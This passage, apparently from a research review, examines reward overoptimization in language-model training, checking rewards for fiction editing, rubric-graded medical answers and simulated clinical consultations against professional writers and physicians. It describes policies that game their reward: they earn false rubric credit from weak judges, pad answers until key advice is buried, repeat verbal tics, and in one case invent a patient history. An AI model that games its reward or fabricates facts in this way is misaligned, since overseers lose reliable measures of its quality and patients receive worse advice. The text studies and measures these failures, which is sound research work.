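| Synthetic Mirror | Established authors and machine imitations | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and machine-written stories | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | Machine drafts, machine edits and expert edits | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
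| LM Arena | Chatbot answers judged by users | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

Other general-purpose models also averaged close to chance, with 51.7% for OpenAI's o1 and 46.0% for DeepSeek-R1. But on Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o consistently preferred the machine imitation, choosing it more than 92% of the time. A policy optimized to satisfy that preference would move away from the authors' prose.

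The writing reward model's near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror may reflect little literary judgment, since an AI detector does just as well. Without that source, the reward model's average falls to 67.9%, compared with 63.5% for o3. The LAMP test set is a better guide to the selection experiment, where every candidate was machine-written, because most of its comparisons are between two machine-written texts and professional writers ranked them.

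### Choosing one revision from twenty

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction or product marketing. Chakrabarty and colleagues had fine-tuned both models on the LAMP edits to mark weak phrases, propose replacements and insert them. The fine-tuned models wrote 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers scored the revisions with the reward model and discarded any that scored below the draft.

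The writers then saw three texts:

- the first draft
- a revision picked at random from those that remained
- the revision with the highest score

Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited the writers through the mailing lists of leading American Master of Fine Arts programs in creative writing. Three writers ranked the pieces in each set by overall quality, giving 300 rankings in total.

The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Comparing the two revisions is the fairer test of selection, because the gain over the draft also includes the benefit of editing. The random revision had already passed a weak filter, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of selection.

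The reward model's preferences matched the experts' in 66% of cases, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. The abstract describes these figures as how often experts preferred the selected text, while the introduction describes them as agreement between the experts and the reward model. The average ranks fit the introduction better. A text's average rank is one plus the average number of texts placed above it, so a rank of 1.58 means that the selected revision won about 71% of its comparisons. For agreement across all three pairs to be 66%, the random revision must have beaten the draft about 56% of the time, which is consistent with their ranks. (The three ranks add up to 5.93 instead of 6, so these shares are approximate.)

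The 300 rankings contain 900 paired judgments. If all were independent, the 66% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But judgments of the same draft are related, and if each draft counted as only one observation, the margin would be about 9 points, which would still put the result above chance.

The selected revision also ranked first on average for each type of writing and each drafting model. Its advantage was greatest for fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this reflects the reward model's training data, which was mostly fiction and contained nothing written by Llama.

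### How far could the writers agree?

The paper's text gives no measure of agreement among the nine writers. The reward model matched the majority of three writers more often than it matched individual writers, which suggests that individual judgments were noisy. The amount of noise is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether 66% is a poor result or close to the best possible.

The calculation that Dekoninck and colleagues applied to their proof graders gives a rough limit on how often a reward model can match an individual writer, if the writers also err independently. If two writers agree on 70% of pairs, each picks the truly better text 82% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match each writer at that rate. If they agree on 60%, about the rate that Stiennon and colleagues found for two labelers judging optimized summaries, the limit drops to 72%, and 66% would be close to it.

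### Agreement and the score gap

An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points. The size of the gap is therefore informative about quality, and a developer could use it to decide when to replace a draft. A revision may introduce a new mistake, and that risk is probably worth taking for a gain of three points but hardly for a gain of 0.3.

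In one set, the draft describes a novelist's memories of his father and scores 3.30. The random revision scores 4.43. The selected revision is about a third shorter and scores 6.84. It omits the line "an embrace that spoke volumes" and much of the commentary on what the memories meant. The writers ranked the three texts in the same order as the scores.

The reward model also responds to small improvements. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the experts' edits in the LAMP test set one at a time, each raised the median score by about 0.2 points, even though the model's training data contained only unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

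However, agreement that rises with the score gap is not an overoptimization curve. The horizontal axis is the difference in score between two texts, and every revision came from a pool of only 20. A wide gap can therefore mean that the draft was weak and the revision fixed it. If the pool held 1,000 revisions, more of the wide gaps could come from revisions with some feature that the reward model overrates. Agreement could then rise less with the gap, or fall.

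Best-of-20 has a KL divergence of about 2.05 nats from the distribution of revisions. That is more than best-of-8 in the mathematics experiment, where experts also confirmed gains, but far less than the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached. The writers' rankings also cover only two points, roughly n = 1 and n = 20, so quality could have peaked at n = 5 and fallen slightly by n = 20. The writers read only two of the 20 revisions, so their rankings can't be used to reconstruct the intermediate values, which Mahdavi and colleagues could do with the fully graded proofs.

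Stronger selection would also depend more on the top of the scale, where the reward model had little training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on edited machine drafts hasn't fully learned to reward better human writing. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5, to the training data. The retrained model gave a median score of 8.9 to other work by award-winning authors, and medians of 4.8 to 6.6 to text that language models wrote from short prompts. But the scores for the added paragraphs were based on the writers' reputations, and professional writers did not judge any of the retrained model's selections.

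### When experts also train the proxy

In the warfarin example, an expert check can expose mistakes that ordinary labelers would miss. The writing reward model learned from experts, so an expert check can't do this in the same way. It mainly tests whether the model's scores still match experts' preferences when the model rates new texts and selects the best of many.

This makes a failure easier to interpret. If the writers had preferred the random revisions, the likely causes would have been errors in what the reward model learned or disagreement among writers, since incompetent labelers could be ruled out.

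But success is weaker evidence of quality in a broader sense. MFA-trained writers may share a taste for restraint and a dislike of sentimental language. A reward model can learn that taste from their edits, and similar writers will then favor prose that fits it in the evaluation. The 51% result on LM Arena suggests that the model's scores have little relation to chatbot users' preferences, though users' votes are noisy and their requests are more varied. The experts' taste may suit a tool for literary writers better than a greeting-card generator.

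Researchers could measure the effect of expertise by training a second reward model on edits by ordinary readers, having both models choose from the same revisions, and asking the same professional writers to compare the choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not run this comparison.

A policy can overoptimize a reward model even when the model was trained on expert data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling policy against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", up from almost none, and an opening that is harmless in a single reply becomes tiresome when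 repeated that often. About half of the decline came from the part of the benchmark that covers natural, unrepetitive language.

The researchers then tried to correct the reward model by expanding its training set of about 30,000 examples with about 15,000 pairs that penalized the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the corrected model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy developed mostly different bad habits. Psychologists did not grade the policies, so the evidence of overoptimization comes from a benchmark and not yet from expert judgment.

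### Policies trained on writing rewards

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a policy on a writing reward and then had professional writers with stated credentials judge its prose. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) involved 28 MFA-trained writers, but it is about fine-tuning on books. The evidence on reward-trained policies comes mostly from benchmarks.

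Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy to write short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When a second language model looked for such habits during training and added penalties for them, the benchmark score fell less, from a peak of 62.1 to 60.5.

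Benchmarks can also miss the problem. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained with two reward models for Chinese writing. One gave each text a single score, while the other wrote a critique of two texts before scoring them. The single-score model was more accurate on held-out pairs of creative and cultural writing, at 64.7% against 57.5%. Yet the policy trained with it sometimes produced gibberish and added long explanations of how well it had met the request. It still scored highest in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark, with 8.87 out of 10 against 8.29 for the other policy. An in-house evaluation model trained on human judgments scored it lower than the other policy, at 2.83 against 3.84. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the reward models may not explain the whole difference.

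People compared two further policies that started from a better-trained model. On 166 prompts, they preferred the critique-trained policy 28 times and the single-score policy 18 times, and called the other 120 pairs equal. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues do not describe the judges.

WritingBench nevertheless remains a common test. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to prefer answers written for a complete request over answers written for the same request with some requirements deleted. This proxy rewards following instructions, which a dull story can also do. Training against it raised one policy's WritingBench score from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100.

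The study closest to an expert test is *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026). Four people graded anonymized outputs; the paper calls them experts but doesn't give their qualifications. The average grade rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The graders used WritingBench's criteria, so they had less freedom than the MFA writers to judge the prose by their own standards. Only one of the benchmark's six fields is literature and art.

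The gain also cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the policies on selected examples, then trained them against a model judge that applied a rubric for each request. The finished policies also received a rubric with every prompt. On WritingBench's automatic score, the smaller policy improved from 0.681 to 0.816 before reinforcement learning and to 0.863 afterwards, so most of the measured gain came before reinforcement learning. They report no expert grades for the policies just before that stage, so it is unclear whether the experts would have noticed the difference it made.

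## Medical answers trained on rubrics and checked against physician-written criteria

Zhao and colleagues trained their writing policies with a separate rubric for each request, a method now common in medicine. A model judge checks each answer against the rubric's weighted criteria, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns. In the studies below, models wrote the training rubrics, while physicians wrote the criteria for checking the trained policies.

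### How a rubric becomes a reward

Some criteria have negative weights because they describe things a good answer avoids. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for avoiding them:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Every weight counts as positive in this sum, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and an invented rubric has seven criteria:

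| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 8 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises regular feeds or fluids | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises light clothing | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to give paracetamol safely | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 | No | No |

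The short answer earns 21 of 30 points, a reward of 0.70. The long answer earns 22 points, or 0.73, even though it omits the most important advice.

Even a lead this small can shape the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual training algorithm for rubrics, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It divides each answer's lead over that average by the spread of scores in the group, so a lead of 0.03 can count as much as a lead of 0.3.

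### Criteria from physicians, verdicts from models

HealthBench, a public test released in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. It also has 34 physician-consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes them as behaviors on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies, responding suitably under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice.

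Physician-written criteria are only partly an expert gold standard, because physicians decide in advance what a good answer should contain but a model decides whether a given answer contains it. This makes the test practical to repeat throughout a training run, but the physicians cannot react to answers they have never seen. In the warfarin example, answer A would get full marks under a rubric that rewarded ruling out ibuprofen and recommending paracetamol, even though it falsely states that paracetamol never affects warfarin.

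### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection with machine-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. The reference was a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the policy's answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

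With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply. The panel's score rose less, from 0.25 to 0.38, then fell to 0.36. The judge and the panel scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so the difference between their scores must come from how they applied the criteria.

To find out how much of the policy's progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate every 25 training steps:

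exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier, so these criteria represent what the policy appears to have just learned. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that no panel member would credit rose from 39% to 65% late in training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smaller policy did.

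The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out. In both cases, further training against that judge achieves little.

Of the judge's false credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to points that the answer only implied, and 29% to statements that were related to what the criterion required but different from it. GPT-OSS-120B made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

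Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the signal measures how much less probable those answers are without it. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

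### Two turning points on physician-written criteria

HealthBench gave a separate check on the two medical runs. GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria to answers from 1,000 conversations, with these results:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

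With the weaker judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their published scores imply 19%. The fall is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale and comes from a single training run, though the score was below the peak at every later check.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar turning point with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. The training judge was again GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench's hard subset. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell much further, by about 22 points. The two studies are not fully independent, because both teams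 worked mainly at Scale AI and trained on RubricHub.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy could not rely on any single criterion. Removing half of the criteria left the peak almost unchanged at 31.5% but raised the later average to 30.1%. This gain of about two points is uncertain, because when they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy twice with the same settings, its later averages differed by 3.1 points (26.2% and 23.1%).

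### Without the rubric, judges preferred the untrained policy

A stronger training judge largely prevented the decline on HealthBench, but it remained unclear whether the answers had improved. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained policy's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

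The panel also rated the answers on a 7-point scale. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher, but factual correctness was 0.85 lower, relevance 1.10 lower and conciseness 2.91 lower. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

The rubrics' weighting is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the score on inclusion from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the score on avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length, and longer answers cover more of the checklist but also have more room for mistakes.

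The judges without the rubric were still instructed to count false claims, mark down padding, and rate a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

The reversal was also weaker, though still present, on HealthBench conversations, possibly because the physicians' rubrics there give more weight to avoiding mistakes. In 718 comparisons where the panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy 68% of the time with the rubric and the untrained policy 57% of the time without it.

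Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same reversal with the same starting policy and the same instructions for comparing answers. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 rated the trained policy's answers better than the untrained policy's only 22.1% of the time. When they changed the reward to combine rubric coverage with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 74.1%. This supports the explanation based on missing penalties, although the correctness labels and the comparisons again came from models.

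### Higher coverage and lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures overoptimization with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its coverage score uses the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Its appropriateness score uses the physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers against both sets.

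Training a 4-billion-parameter policy on RubricHub's medical prompts raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. All three training runs ended with appropriateness between 24 and 29. An 8-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so whether the policy seemed to improve depended on which set the researchers consulted.

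Appropriateness also fell early. When the researchers repeated the smaller policy's training and tested it every 50 steps, the score had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first test, so any initial improvement must have ended before then.

For the consensus-set prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote a reply of 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that it failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires a suitably urgent recommendation to seek care that is neither alarmist nor lost in a wordy answer. The other requires the policy to ask for missing facts or give advice for each likely situation. The baby's age is one such fact, because a fever in the first three months of life calls for urgent assessment.

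A long reply can mention all of this and still not tell a parent quickly enough whether to go to a hospital. A policy trained on the same prompts with a modified reward met both criteria in a reply of 5,277 characters.

### Testing length, the judge and the KL penalty

Length could explain the low appropriateness score, since training made the answers about four times as long. When the researchers halved the response limit, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed, at 27.1. This does not fully rule out length, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained policy's. The policy with the modified reward provides stronger evidence against length, because it scored 36.8 with answers longer than the shortened ones.

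Scores fell under each evaluation judge, but by different amounts. They fell from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge, but only from 78.0 to 69.8 when the judge was from the same model family as the training judge. The judge most like the training judge was therefore the most lenient, just as each COMET-QE metric had overrated translations that the other selected.

The researchers also tried KL penalties of different strengths:

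| Penalty coefficient β | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 12,700 |
| No penalty | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |

The strongest penalty preserved most of the policy's appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy from changing much. The weaker penalties removed more than half of the coverage gain but almost none of the damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty worked much like stopping earlier on the same curve. The trade-off was less simple here, since the policy with β = 0.01 did worse on both scores than the one with β = 0.04.

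The training data does not explain the fall either. When the researchers fine-tuned the same starting policy to imitate answers published with RubricHub, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage to about 35. Each of those answers was the best of six by rubric score, a light selection of less than one nat. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, improved one score and badly damaged the other. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned policy copied ready-made answers and did not have to discover its own.

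### The weighted sum and the missing criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the fall to the weighted sum. Points for easy criteria can make up for missing the decisive one, as they did for the long answer in the invented rubric. The researchers tested this incentive before training by editing the policy's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

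They then had a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. If the first three criteria in the invented rubric form one group and the last four form another, the short answer now earns 18 of 30 points and the long answer 12, so their order reverses.

The researchers also tried a single overall score for the whole checklist, and a method called ProRubric, the modified reward mentioned above. ProRubric rewrites each group as a short description of success and failure. These were the results after training:

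| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum with one added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing them is part of the cause. But ProRubric still ended 17 points below the untrained policy. Points from one group can make up for failing another, so the policy is still rewarded for adding material.

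The same experiments also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important failings. The added criterion in the table requires the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it while keeping the weighted sum recovered almost as much as grouping did. The researchers do not count it as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. This overlap also makes it a less independent test, but the combined result suggests that both the weighted sum and the missing criteria matter.

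Training with the weighted sum lowered scores on a general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing.

### No clinician graded the trained policies' answers

The main weakness of all this evidence is that no clinician graded the trained policies' answers. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but models graded the answers against them. Models also made all the comparisons that didn't use a rubric.

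Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical experts, using about 3,200 verdicts on answers to 100 prompts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for pass and fail verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds, so a judge that passes everything gets a low macro-F1.

The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is within the range of agreement between human graders. Counting only the failures that all three models agreed on gave 80.5, no better than the best single member. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which combining the judges brought only limited improvement.

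This check used ordinary answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not answers from a policy that had learned to satisfy a rubric. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, about four points below the panel. Yet when a policy was trained against GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected most of the new credit it gave late in training, so the modest difference in agreement was a poor guide to how unreliable the judge would be in training.

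Ordinary answers trigger a judge's mistakes only by chance, but training reinforces whatever triggers them. A pattern that wrongly earns a high score from the judge in one answer out of a hundred can become the policy's normal style. Training did not use the panel, but any mistakes the panel shared with the training judge could still become more common.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains direct evidence that judges become harder to trust after the policy is trained. It compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdict on each physician-consensus criterion with the verdict of a model from the training judge's family. On the untrained policy's answers, the model from the judge's family accepted 27.5% of all criteria while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected them. After training, that share was between 44% and 46%. By the same reasoning as for the proof graders, the minimum possible average error rate of the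 two models rose from 14% to 22%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems the more reliable of the two because the policy had not trained against a model from its family, but its agreement with physicians is also limited. On HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, it scored 0.62 on a measure similar to macro-F1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, which is a concern when the answers run to thousands of characters.

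The concern remains despite high agreement figures from other medical tests. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model judge matched trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items, but all the answers came from one model, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for other models. Agreement also depends on which human reference is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

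Grading by clinicians could move the results in either direction. Clinicians might judge that a long reply about a feverish baby conveys the urgency well enough, which would mean the measured fall in appropriateness is too large. They might also find medical errors that every model missed, in which case the scores are too high.

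## Simulated clinical training judged by practicing clinicians

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google language model, to conduct whole medical consultations by text. The team was mostly from Google DeepMind and Google Research. A model judge supplied the reward. Physicians then compared the model's work before and after training without knowing which was which, a comparison missing from the HealthBench studies.

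### Consultations with a simulated patient

Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patient, following a role written in advance. In one role, the patient is a 33-year-old woman whose lips began to swell overnight. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this reaction. If the policy asks what medication she takes, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug only if the policy asks for the name, which it needs to be sure of the cause.

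The patients give short replies and answer only the first question when the policy asks several at once. After a conversation of up to 60 turns, the policy submits a diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, an urgency level, a management plan and clinical notes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more than 57,000 such cases for training. About 5,000 depend on a fact the patient withholds, and about 2,600 involve a difficult patient, such as one who plays down the signs of a heart attack.

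### The reward

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge. It rated each consultation with the correct diagnosis in view, mostly on scales from 1 to 5, and the ratings were combined as follows:

reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each term in the brackets ranges from 0 to 1, and the penalties total at most 3. Raising every management rating by one point adds 0.25 to the reward. Recommending a harmful treatment subtracts 3 points, which reduces the reward for an otherwise perfect consultation to 0. Inventing clinical information subtracts 2. Conversations of 30 turns lose 0.1, and this penalty grows to 1.0 at 40 turns.

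Training used GRPO, as in the rubric studies. The median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23 by step 100. History-taking improved fastest but leveled off after about 75 steps, while communication was still improving when training ended.

On 200 new cases, the training judge's rating of overall management rose from 3.98 to 4.52. On 200 new cases with difficult patients, the policy missed a warning sign in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that these results mainly show that the policy learned to optimize its reward, and they treat tests on other cases as their main evidence.

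### The physicians' comparison

Clinicians designed 299 new cases for the physicians' comparison. Both versions of the policy worked inside the same software framework, which supplied instructions and tools. The framework's developers had tuned it on the untrained version, which should have made the trained version's advantage harder to show.

The researchers sampled 100 cases and excluded three because of discrepancies in the patient simulation. A panel of board-certified physicians, meaning they had passed the examinations of a medical specialty, reviewed both complete consultations for each case, labeled A and B in random order. They marked which consultation was better, and by how much, on each of eight aspects. The study protocol doesn't give the size of the panel or a measure of agreement among its members.

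Overall, the clinicians preferred the trained policy in 85 of the 97 cases (87.6%) and the untrained one in 10 (10.3%), with two ties. If the cases are independent, the 95% interval for the 87.6% is about 80% to 93%. The average rating was +1.21 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.39) on a scale from −2 to +2, where +2 means the trained policy was much better.

If a perfect judge picked the best of seven consultations by the untrained policy, that consultation would beat a fresh one by the same policy at most 87.5% of the time. The trained policy's win rate, as judged by the physicians, was about as high.

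Gemini-based judges also scored both versions on all 299 cases, using rubrics similar to the training reward. The table shows the physicians' preferences next to the closest automated score, where one exists.

| Aspect | Physicians preferred the trained policy | Average preference (−2 to +2) | Automated score (1 to 5), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | +1.21 | 3.93 → 4.43 |
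| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | +1.42 | – |
| Appropriateness of management plan | 75.3% | +0.93 | 4.72 → 4.82 |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | +0.89 | 4.98 → 5.00 |
| Naturalness | 47.4% | +0.56 | 2.52 → 3.24 |
| Safety of management plan | 42.3% | +0.53 | 4.73 → 4.80 |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | +0.33 | – |
| Accuracy (no invented facts) | 77.3% ties | +0.07 | – |

The automated score for overall impression averages rubrics written for each case, so it only loosely matches the physicians' overall judgment. The physicians and the automated judges agreed on the direction of change wherever both rated it, but they disagreed about where the policy had improved most. A proxy that has reached its ceiling can miss real improvement as well as real decline, and the automated diagnosis score had almost no room to rise above 4.98. Physicians still preferred the trained policy's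 diagnostic work in two thirds of cases.

Physicians rated the two versions equally safe in 54.6% of cases and the trained version less safe in 3.1%. Two plans with the same dangerous omission would tie, so a tie doesn't mean both plans were safe.

Accuracy was the only aspect without a significant difference. In one published example, the untrained policy cut short a consultation about a possible minor stroke and then invented a medical history for its notes, while the trained policy asked for the history. The ratings provide little evidence that training reduced such fabrications in general.

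### Higher scores without a clinician's preference

Liévin and colleagues also found that the automated score rose more in the cases where physicians preferred the trained policy. The median increase was 0.61 points in those 85 cases and 0.31 in the other 12, a statistically significant difference.

The score therefore contains information about physicians' preferences, but it is biased toward the trained policy. A developer who treated every score increase as an improvement would have counted improvements in at least half of the 12 cases where physicians saw none. Liévin and colleagues suggest that the bias arose because the policy had been trained against similar judges. Physicians may also have been mistaken in some of those 12 cases, which would make the bias smaller than it appears.

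### What two points can show

A before-and-after comparison can show whether gains in reward carry over to physicians' judgments. The policy's reward rose during training, and physicians who had no part in that reward preferred the trained policy. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark graded by another model.

The comparison can't show whether quality had already peaked. Gao and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning curve on which the gain stays positive long after the peak, so a policy can beat its starting point whether training stopped before the peak or well after it. For instance, a researcher who tested only the start and end of the HealthBench run with GPT-4o-mini as its judge would have considered it a plain success.

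Physicians preferred the trained policy so strongly that it had probably not lost most of its gain, but an earlier version might have won even more often. The version from step 75 would be a good one to test, because history-taking had leveled off by then and physicians most favored the trained policy on information gathering. If they compared it with the final version, the result would show whether the remaining training helped.

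The effect of further training is equally uncertain. The policy kept running up against the 30-turn limit, and extra questions could eventually burden patients more than they help the diagnosis. Oncologists who reviewed 100 cancer consultations, also without knowing which version produced each one, found a possible early sign of this. They said the trained policy took more targeted histories and recognized warning signs earlier, but repeatedly asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis. The paper describes this review only in words and gives no win rate. Liévin and colleagues cite overoptimization as a risk for rewards like theirs and say their training was too short to show how far the method can go.

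The developers were also evaluating their own system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work, and the training code and model weights are not public. Hiding the labels kept the physicians from deliberately favoring the company's new version, but the developers still chose the cases, the aspects to rate and the version to test. A developer also has more reason to publish a comparison its system won than one it lost. Physicians judged 99 of the 100 sampled cases realistic for both versions, but no real patients took part.

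### Why the gain may have transferred

This result contrasts with that of Mahmoud and colleagues, where model judges preferred the untrained policy's answers to those of the rubric-trained policies once the rubric was removed. Liévin and colleagues did not test why the physicians agreed, so the explanations below are conjecture.

The reward may have been harder to exploit than the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used. It heavily penalizes harmful advice and also penalizes long conversations, whereas those rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar safeguard in an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on simulated consultations. Any reply with a negative safety rating received the lowest possible reward. Without this rule, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. On a test set of 500 cases, that would be a rise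 from four to nine, which could be chance. The team also used its own model judge to rate the replies.

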